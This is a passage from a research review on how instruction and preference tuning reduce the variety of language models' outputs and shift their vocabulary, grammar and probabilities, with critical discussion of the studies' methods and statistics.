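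RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning spares variety, because these models had also changed less in other respects. A model that still behaves much like its base model will retain most of its variety. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. When a language model compared their stories with the base model's, it preferred theirs about half the time.

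Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 makes the loss look only slightly smaller than it is. The base model's average SBERT score was 11% lower at that temperature than at its recommended settings.

### More words for fewer ideas

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words. "Landlord keeps deposit, tenant wants advice" and "How can a renter recover money the owner won't return?" share almost no words, but they summarise the same post. A set of such summaries has a high EAD and a low SBERT score.

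Olmo 3 moved in this direction on several open-ended tasks. On story prompts, the EAD score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the SBERT score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Among 16 stories, the effective number of different ones fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

Some of the rise in EAD probably comes from less repetition within each story rather than greater differences between stories. The measure pools the n-grams from all 16 stories, so a base model that repeats itself within a story gets a low score. Base models repeat themselves more at low temperatures, and the Olmo base model's EAD on this task was 0.36 at its recommended settings, rather than 0.23. On XSum, EAD fell instead, from 0.67 to 0.59 for Think and 0.48 for Instruct, so both wording and meaning became less varied.

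Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found the reverse pattern: preference tuning made sentence structure less varied but preserved variety of meaning. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different models and measures, and in Think, at least, preference tuning removed little semantic variety compared with the supervised stage before it. Shypula and colleagues also concentrated on outputs that met a quality standard, which matters because incoherent answers can differ endlessly.

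On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested subjects, Think's SBERT score was 78% below the base model's, but its NLI score stayed just above 1. Its answers had become similar in overall meaning but still contradicted each other somewhat more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different opinions or was just inconsistent.

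### Does written reasoning cause the narrowing?

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this might make all 16 answers more alike. To check, Karouzos and colleagues started Think's reply with an empty reasoning section, which made it answer straight away. They compared only the final answers, with and without reasoning.

Variety stayed low on 12 of the 15 tasks. The SBERT score went from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories, where the base model scored 0.540. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a test of Python programming. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that variety did not recover on any task.

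Their summarisation figures don't fit that conclusion. Without reasoning, the SBERT score for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The score rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the base model scored 0.279, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum, where the base model scored 0.451.

Without reasoning, Think's summaries were more varied but much worse. The share that a language model judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 38% to 12.5% for Reddit posts. The added variety may therefore consist mostly of failed summaries, which would support the view that good answers still varied little. But nobody has measured the variety of the good summaries separately, and Think's training had not prepared it to answer without reasoning. The experiment shows that written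 reasoning isn't needed for the narrowing on most tasks, but not how much it contributes to the narrowing in summarisation.

### How much of the loss is wrong answers?

A base model that solves a sum in five wrong ways has more varied answers than a tuned model that gets it right every time. Few people would miss that kind of variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated the SBERT score twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones alone. If the base model's two scores are A and C, and the tuned model's are A′ and C′, the share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

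(C − C′) / (A − A′)

Researchers divided the loss of variety into genuine narrowing and quality control. By the researchers' count, genuine narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems, 38% on MBPP (a set of short Python exercises) and less than 10% on HumanEval.

These percentages are uncertain, because the average scores in the paper's appendix give higher shares for the final Think model (about 95% on IFEval, 70% on mathematics and 65% on MBPP). On MBPP, the score fell by 0.202 for all answers (from 0.291 to 0.089) and by 0.132 for correct ones (from 0.196 to 0.064), and 0.132 is 65% of 0.202. Under both calculations, the tasks rank in the same order, and most of the loss on mathematics and IFEval affected correct answers.

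The HumanEval result has a weaker basis. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts each, so any variety among its correct answers comes from at most 23 problems. These are presumably the easier ones, which may have few sensible solutions. On the other problems, nearly all its variety consisted of mistakes, and almost any useful training would have removed it.

The overall SBERT score can hide a loss of variety among correct answers, as it did for one of the RL-Zero models. After longer training on programming, this model solved 67% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 2% for the base model. Its overall SBERT score rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but its score among correct answers was 0.071, below the base model's 0.123.

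Stories, summaries and opinions have no answer key, so Karouzos and colleagues could not divide the loss on those tasks in the same way. Some of the base model's variety on them probably came from text that ignored the request. The judge rated the tuned models' stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. But a good story prompt allows many good stories, so higher quality alone doesn't seem to explain why 16 attempts amount to only 2.6 effective ones. The loss is probably most harmful on these tasks, where its size is also least certain.

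### Narrower than what?

The losses so far are relative to a base model, but a base model's variety isn't necessarily the right amount. Skobelev, Fithian and Han used human answers as the standard in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They start from the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σₐ p(a)²

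Suppose 50% of people choose the first answer to a survey question, 30% the second and 20% the third. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If a model chooses the same answers with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, two of its responses agree with probability 0.665. The *collision ratio* R is the model's probability of agreement divided by the human one, here 1.75. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are less varied than people's.

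They then ask whether fine-tuning on a limited sample pushes R in a particular direction. If b is the average error in the model's probabilities over many repeated training runs, the expected ratio is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

The variance between runs always raises R. For example, if people split 50–50, one run might produce a 60–40 model and another a 40–60 model. Their average is right, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The squared error ‖b‖² can't lower R, but the last term can. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to answers that are common among people, which may happen if the model starts out spreading its guesses widely. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a model too narrow or too varied.

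With enough data the error has to shrink in either case. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the human distribution and q the model's. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

The researchers tested four small models from Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen). On three large social surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning, while the fourth was close to 1. A small amount of fine-tuning raised the fourth model's ratio to 2.2 on one survey. After more than roughly 3,000 fine-tuning examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two programs' structures were instead of looking for exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and the Qwen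 models were more varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level.

These results are consistent with the Olmo 3 losses, because the models described as base models had already been instruction-tuned and the only training added was supervised. Supervised fine-tuning can repair an earlier collapse in variety when the examples are answers from thousands of people, but it can cause one when they come from two language models. More preference data does not repair a collapse, because the training target can itself be narrow.

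### What similarity scores leave out

Most of these findings depend on embeddings, which have no natural threshold for calling two texts the same. Jiang and colleagues (2025) used them to argue that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", giving similar answers to open-ended questions both within and across models. They compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which always look far apart because they differ in topic and vocabulary.

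Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead measured the similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. Same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the reported convergence remains.

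The lack of variety was also clear without embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. The rest used many less common comparisons, including a pickpocket, a sculptor and a glacier.

The Olmo 3 comparison avoids part of this problem because the base and tuned models answer the same prompts, so similarity from a shared topic affects both. The fall from 0.32 to 0.12 is a real narrowing by this measure, but a score of 0.12 doesn't mean the answers express one idea.

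Embeddings also don't match human judgement especially well. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. Matching the responses sentence by sentence raised it to 0.61. For form, the correlation was only 0.14. In one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85, people rated similarity of meaning 3 out of 5 and similarity of form 1 out of 5.

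Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 tuned models on 25 measures, using the average distance between answers from one model, from different models, and from random pairs across all prompts:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is 1 when two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs do. For embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within one model, so N was 0.91. For the way responses end, N was 0.10. The models' responses were therefore similar in content, but each model ended them in its own way.

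They also compared models released from 2024 to 2026 in five families. Variety within a model changed significantly on 22 measures, and newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of them. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, which alone would suggest that they were converging, but rose by 9.6% at the sentence level. The models also differed in size and design, so the trend can't be attributed to any particular kind of training.

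The clearest evidence about training comes from Qiu and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The answers therefore kept becoming more similar in meaning after the supervised stage, while the models came to differ more in how they opened and closed their responses and in whether they used headings. Qiu and colleagues treated the base models only as a reference, because those models needed three worked examples in the prompt to answer in a comparable way.

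## How do word choice and grammar change?

Diversity scores measure how much a model's answers differ from one another, but do not identify the words and constructions they share. Linguists count those words and constructions directly, usually by comparing a model's continuation of a human text with the original. In English, base models' continuations tend to be closer to human writing than tuned models' are, though tuning does not change the frequency of every word or construction in the same direction in every model.

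### Words that tuned models overuse

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, had six models continue thousands of English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The tuned Llama 3 70B overused similar words, but at lower rates, such as 47 times the human rate for "palpable". The words its base model overused most were "bananas" and "paperback", which seem to be accidents of particular texts. The smaller Llama base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times.

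Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found little support for the idea that ChatGPT overuses certain words because they were common in its pretraining text. They studied 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had suddenly become more common in medical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They weren't especially common in any national variety of English either, which counts against a popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria passed on their own usage. But the samples for most varieties held only about a million words each, which is small for studying rare words.

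In a later study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a matched pair, Llama 3.2 3B Base and Instruct. They cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had both models continue from the first half. GPT-4o removed loops and chatty remarks from the results, which left over two million words per model. A tagging program then reduced each word to its dictionary form and part of speech, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together, and a chi-square test picked out the words whose frequency differed significantly. Some of the largest increases were:

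| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a text collection of this size, so the exact ratios are unreliable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct continued the topic. But the list as a whole does reflect overuse, since 813 of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base were also more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

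Juzek and Ward also collected 32 words that earlier studies had named as overused by language models, and found 28 of them on their own list. Four of the 32 are forms of "delve" and three are forms of "underscore", so the overlap covers fewer than 28 distinct words. The overlap is still large, and it links the words people complain about to something that happens after pretraining.

Juzek and Ward think that learning from human feedback, which for Llama 3 means DPO, causes word overuse. They argue that supervised fine-tuning is not known to cause it, but Instruct differs from Base in both stages, so their comparison cannot separate the effects.

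### Do raters prefer these words?

If human feedback is responsible, people should prefer texts that contain the words. To test this, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each version by adding up, for every word in it, how much more often Instruct used that word than Base did. After removing versions with notorious words such as "delve", they chose 30 pairs of versions that differed widely in score but were nearly equal in length.

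Researchers recruited 400 people from Africa, South-East Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters. About half the ratings passed checks for attention and reading speed. In those 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that. Their chi-square test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and took its result as confirmation, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero when it should be compared with 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance.

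People chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have learned to associate the word with chatbots, as participants in the 2024 study seemed to have done with "delve".

A preference of 52.4% could still have a large effect if it is real. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. At the optimum of KL-penalised training, that difference multiplies the probability of the preferred version relative to the other by 2.6 at β = 0.1, and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. The comparison is between two whole abstracts, one of them packed with overused words, so the effect of any single word would be smaller. Raters' tastes could therefore produce the overuse without anyone noticing those tastes, but the experiment only weakly supports the claim that raters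 have them.

### Nouns, participles and register

Grammar changes as well. Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to compare kinds of writing. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door behind her", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations, which are nouns such as "development" formed from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often, and passives that name no agent about half as often. The tuned Llama 3 models also favoured participial clauses and nominalisations, while their base models used most features about as often as people did. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

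A simple classifier that adds up the features could distinguish most models' writing from human writing with at least 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the Llama base models. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did better on the base models, so their writing also differed somewhat from human writing. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) still found the preference for participles and nominalisations in nearly every combination of model and text type it examined, except that Qwen models did not show it in creative writing.

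Individual features are easier to interpret when they occur together. Stories contain many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, and legal contracts contain few of either, so linguists combine these features into one dimension, narrativity. Milička and colleagues used six such dimensions for English. For each dimension d, they took the average difference between a model's continuation and the real one, and divided it by the standard error of the difference between two halves of the same human text:

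b_d = average shift of the model in d / standard error of the shift between human halves

The overall score is the length of the resulting vector, √(b₁² + … + b₆²), and a low score means a close imitation.

Most models moved English texts from a conversational style towards an informational one. They also tended to spell out references where the original used words such as "here" and "now", which depend on the situation for their meaning. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best overall score, and its continuations differed from the originals about as much as the second half of a human text differs from the first. Davinci-002 was particularly good at leaving references implicit. The tuned Llama imitated many texts well but failed completely on others, which all had similar scores regardless of the original's style.

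The size of the shift also depends on the genre and the prompt. GPT-3.5's plain completion and chat modes differed mostly on fiction and very little on news and academic texts, though neither mode is a true base model. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5's style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with a short prompt. Temperature had no systematic effect.

It is unknown whether base models also imitate Czech better, because neither davinci-002 nor Llama could produce usable Czech. The best Czech score, almost 40 for Claude 3 Opus, would have been among the worst in English. The two scales are not quite comparable, since the Czech one has eight dimensions and a different human baseline. However, the Czech texts also shifted on more of their dimensions.

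### A smaller range of constructions

A writer can use each construction at a normal rate overall and still vary less from sentence to sentence. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, therefore measured the variety of constructions in news writing. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. They parsed the results with the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that linguists have written by hand over decades. For each sentence, the grammar identifies the constructions that build its phrases and the *lexical type* of each word, such as a verb that needs an object or a countable noun.

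To summarise how evenly a text uses these types, the researchers borrowed two measures that ecologists apply to species:

Shannon index: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Simpson index: D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, and D is the probability that two randomly chosen items are of different types (one minus the collision probability). If a writer uses three constructions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, H is 1.03 and D is 0.62. With shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, H falls to 0.61 and D to 0.335. H is more sensitive than D to rare types.

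Human journalists used the most varied constructions, with little change between 2023 and 2025. Base models from 2023 came second, and newer tuned models came last. The older base models used more varied lexical types than the journalists did, and the newer models again came last. The older models produced more pronouns and quoted speech. The newer ones relied on adjectives, common nouns and verbs with objects, and avoided names and dates. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against factual errors makes the newer models vague. That would make sense for a model given only a headline, but nobody has tested it.

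Their comparison mixes tuning with model generation, because every older model was a base model and every newer one was tuned. The prompts differed too. The newer models received instructions to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences, which could itself encourage long, packed sentences. The closest thing to a matched pair is Mistral 7B, for which they tested an early base version and a later tuned one:

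| Writer | Average sentence length in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Sentences the grammar could parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 93.4% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.4 | 38% | 97.3% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 25.9 | 4% | 98.3% |

The tuned model wrote longer sentences that the grammar could nevertheless parse more often, and it almost stopped writing short ones.

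Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) made a better-matched comparison in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*. They tested base and tuned versions of six models on story writing, and measured grammatical variety by the average distance between sentences' parse trees. The tuned versions had less varied grammar and, to a smaller extent, less varied meaning. In OLMo, an earlier model from the institute that made Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning changed little, while DPO reduced grammatical variety. This supports Gude and colleagues' suspicion that tuning, and not just model generation, narrows grammar.

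The two studies seem to disagree about vocabulary because they measured different things. Guo and colleagues, who found that tuning made vocabulary richer, counted distinct words and short word sequences, while the other study counted lexical types, which are grammatical categories. A model that writes "tapestry", "camaraderie" and "solace" where another repeats one plain noun uses more distinct words but no more types. Guo and colleagues also sampled at low randomness, where base models tend to repeat themselves, so part of the gain in vocabulary may just be less repetition.

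The tuned models also used a narrower range of grammar than people. Over 99% of the models' sentence structures fell within the human range, but the models covered only 35% (Llama) to 75% (Qwen) of the structures in human stories.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that, across sixteen models, tuning increased the grammatical overlap between a reply and the previous turn in a conversation, and every tuned model exceeded the human level. But when the researchers held the structure of the reply constant, tuning reduced the reuse of the previous turn's grammar. One possible explanation is that tuned models rely on common constructions, which the other speaker is likely to have used too, so their replies can overlap with the previous turn without imitating it.

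### Em dashes

Tuning can remove em dashes, even though many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten everyday topics. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model produced none in 9,241. At the base model's rate, the tuned model would have produced four or five, so zero is suggestive, but the base model's four could easily have come from one or two essays.

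Other developers' tuned models gave very different results. Freeburg asked for 1,000-word essays, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to avoid markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. The em dashes per 1,000 words were:

| Model | No restrictions | No markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 |
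| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. However, its em dashes were unusually hard to suppress, and it still used 3.9 per 1,000 words in a separate run that explicitly banned them. Use also varies by genre. GPT-4o used very few em dashes in Gude and colleagues' news paragraphs, although journalists use them often.

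Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark breaks with dashes from pretraining text full of markdown, and that human feedback then strengthens or suppresses the habit. Llama's base model did use more markdown than its tuned version, with 28 instances compared with 5. But outsiders cannot check whether tuning raised GPT-4.1's dash rate, because they lack access to OpenAI's base models. As Freeburg acknowledges, the theory is also hard to test because it uses tuning to explain both high and low dash rates.

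### Tracing a word to a reward

Developers can inspect rewards and training data that outsiders never see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the spread of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses, mostly in metaphors. Its use rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later analysis found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

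The company compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with either word. The company applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

Some of the model's own outputs then went into supervised fine-tuning data, where OpenAI found many more mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone identified the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. This case is stronger evidence that a reward can create a verbal habit than any comparison of finished models. The habit also reached a later model through supervised fine-tuning, as the narrowness produced by RLHF may have reached text-davinci-002.

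### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four tuned models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story. They used five wordings of the request and collected 1,000 stories per wording from each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can do some work to trace where such word choices come from.

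The Olmo 3 training data let them look for the source. The words were rare in the pretraining text, including its fiction. The data for the later stages contained 78,958 stories, of which 3,053, or just under 4%, had any of the eleven words. The share was higher in the later stages:

| Stage | Stories | Share with any of the eleven words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
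| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few stories have a disproportionate influence. They speculate that training steers the model towards harmless stories, since many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters.

A simpler reason may be that a request saying only "write a story" resembles the generic stories in the data, where the eleven words may be far more common than 4%. Much of the story data is fan fiction, in which the characters already have names, and the lighthouse stories are concentrated among the generic ones. The DPO figures also cover only the preferred stories. If the rejected stories contained the words just as often, the preferences would not have trained the model to favour those words. Hamilton and Mimno did not run the strongest test, which would be to remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model, so they have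 found a likely source of the habit but not shown that it is the cause.

When language models are told not to use familiar character names, they start repeating new ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They split the collision probability of the characters' names into a part from names that were already common in a model's ordinary stories and a part from names that were not. A list of banned names reduced the first part but raised the second. The replacements were also less natural, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half.

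Training documents may therefore explain why the character is called Elias, but not why a model that can't use Elias repeatedly chooses another name. The models can produce other names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues had them write each story with placeholders for names and then propose five sets of names through verbalized sampling, repetition fell by 89% on average. Using a running count of previously used names to choose among those sets brought the reduction to 95%, and lowered the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

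## Do a tuned model's probabilities still mean what a base model's do?

A language model can assign probabilities to text that people wrote, as well as write its own. Researchers have long used base models' probabilities to study how people read, which sentences are grammatical, how sure a model is of an answer and how opinions divide in a population. This works because pretraining rewards probabilities that match real text. If a base model gives a word a 20% probability, that word should come next in roughly a fifth of similar passages. Preference tuning rewards good answers instead, so a tuned model's 20% may reflect only how often the model itself would write the word.

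### Predicting other people's text

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A lower perplexity means a model predicts a text better. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given every token a probability of 1/4.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models with that of tuned models made from them. They used nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, news published after the models were built, and conversations with chatbots. The tuned models had higher (worse) perplexity on all nine, including the chatbot conversations. Those conversations contain the words of many users and other assistants, and training a model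 to give its own best answer does little to teach it to predict them.

Li and colleagues trained base and tuned models further on text from each collection to test whether tuning only hides an ability that a little practice would restore. The tuned models still did worse, which shows that the ability doesn't come back easily. Longer training might have closed the gap, though, since the base models started ahead.

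Sharper probabilities alone cannot explain why the tuned Llama 2 predicts real text less well than its base model. Sharpening, such as by lowering the temperature, doesn't change the order in which a model ranks tokens. Li and colleagues checked that order with the Shannon game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one, and the tuned model did worse than the base model.

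The tuned models were more confident than the base models only on text they had written themselves. On that text, they gave their top token an average probability of nearly 90%, while the base models stayed below 70% on both their own text and human text. On human text, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. The tuned models' higher confidence on their own text matters when a program feeds a model's output back to it.

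### Anchor spans

Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts to see what makes this writing so predictable. They sampled the tuned models with top-p at 0.9 and the base models at 0.7, so that both produced a similar variety of short word sequences overall. Even so, the most common ten-token run for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the tuned model's answers, and a run of 25 tokens, about the length of a sentence, appeared in a quarter of them.

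They then lined up the 100 answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align genetic sequences. It finds matching passages even when one answer has extra words before them. An *anchor span* is a stretch of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same place in the alignment in at least 20% of the answers. The tuned models' answers often passed through several anchor spans in the same order, with varied text in between. The base model's answers about gene editing had no anchor spans. The tuned models' answers overlapped most at the beginning and end.

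A tuned model can therefore have a real choice of words at one point in an answer and almost none a few words later.

Li and colleagues suggest that tuned models use anchor spans to plan their text. A model that is likely to reach a particular sentence can prepare for it, while a base model has to allow for anything that might follow in a real document. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier to predict upcoming tokens from Llama 2 7B's internal activity. It predicted the tuned model's later tokens more accurately than the base model's. But predictable text is easier for any predictor, and the base model's activity also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's activity predicted the base model's. The experiment supports the claim that tuning concentrates probability, but it is weak evidence of planning.

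They also argue that a model of fixed size must give up some predictive ability to act well, because acting well requires a predictable future, while predicting documents means representing uncertainty accurately. This remains a conjecture. A large enough model could in principle behave one way after an assistant marker and another way in plain text, and their comparison of finished models cannot rule that out. The comparison also can't separate the damage done by supervised fine-tuning from that done by preference tuning.

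### Surprisal and reading times

People read predictable words faster. Psycholinguists express predictability as *surprisal*, in bits:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, asked whether tuned models' surprisals predict reading times better than base models' do. They used English reading data from the Dundee Corpus, which records eye movements, and Natural Stories, in which people pressed a key to reveal each word. For every language model, they fitted two regressions. The first predicted a word's reading time from the length and frequency of that word and the two before it. The second added the surprisals of all three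 words. A language model's score is how much adding its surprisals improved the fit.

For the five open-weight matched pairs, the results on the Dundee Corpus were:

| Model | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, tuned | Reading score, base | Reading score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76 | 153 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75 | 123 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 112 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 98 | 132 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
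| Falcon 40B | 78 | 93 | 8.5 | 9.1 |

The tuned model had higher perplexity than the base model in every pair, and on Natural Stories too. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result on different text. Perplexity doubled for Llama 2 7B, so on average the tuned model gave each real word half the probability that the base model did.

The reading scores are less clear. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that tuned models are often worse at simulating human reading, but in these five pairs the tuned model's surprisal did better in three cases on the Dundee Corpus and in all five on Natural Stories. Their conclusion also draws on scores based on entropy, the surprisal a model expects before it sees the word, which were lower for the tuned models in 13 of 20 comparisons. The rest of their evidence compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with davinci-002, which may not be their base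 model. Overall, tuning lowered the score in 19 of 34 comparisons.

Taking perplexity into account reveals a more consistent pattern: base models that were worse at predicting text were better at predicting reading times. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, scored 15.7 on the Dundee Corpus, nearly twice Llama 2 70B's score. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) summarises earlier work that traced this pattern mainly to nouns, verbs and other content words, which large models predict more easily than people do.

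The tuned models resembled human readers less than their perplexity would suggest, scoring below the trend line for base models in 32 of 34 settings. Tuning had raised their perplexity, which might be expected to increase the resemblance. Kuribayashi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but it overstates the evidence because the 34 settings come from only seven tuned models and two sets of readers. The pattern is still hard to dismiss. A small base model seems to make mistakes that resemble a reader's, such as failing to predict a rare word, while a tuned model makes different ones.

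Kuribayashi and colleagues also tried using prompts to make the tuned models process sentences more as people do. Prompts based on the theory that readers settle for a rough, "good-enough" analysis of a sentence improved the scores, but small base models still scored better. Asking the models directly how hard the words were to process worked less well than using their probabilities.

*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) found similarly mixed results when it tested whether words that people rated as novel metaphors also had high surprisal. Tuning strengthened the relationship only for Llama models on one group of datasets and weakened it elsewhere. For modelling human reading, the size of the base model matters more than tuning, and there is no sign that preference tuning makes a model's predictions more like people's.

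### Grammar from probabilities

Linguists test a model's knowledge of grammar with *minimal pairs*, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The sentences have to be nearly identical because probability also depends on how common the message is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the example of "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", which are all grammatical, although people on Earth have far more occasion to write the first. An ungrammatical version of a common message can therefore be more probable than a grammatical sentence with an unusual one.

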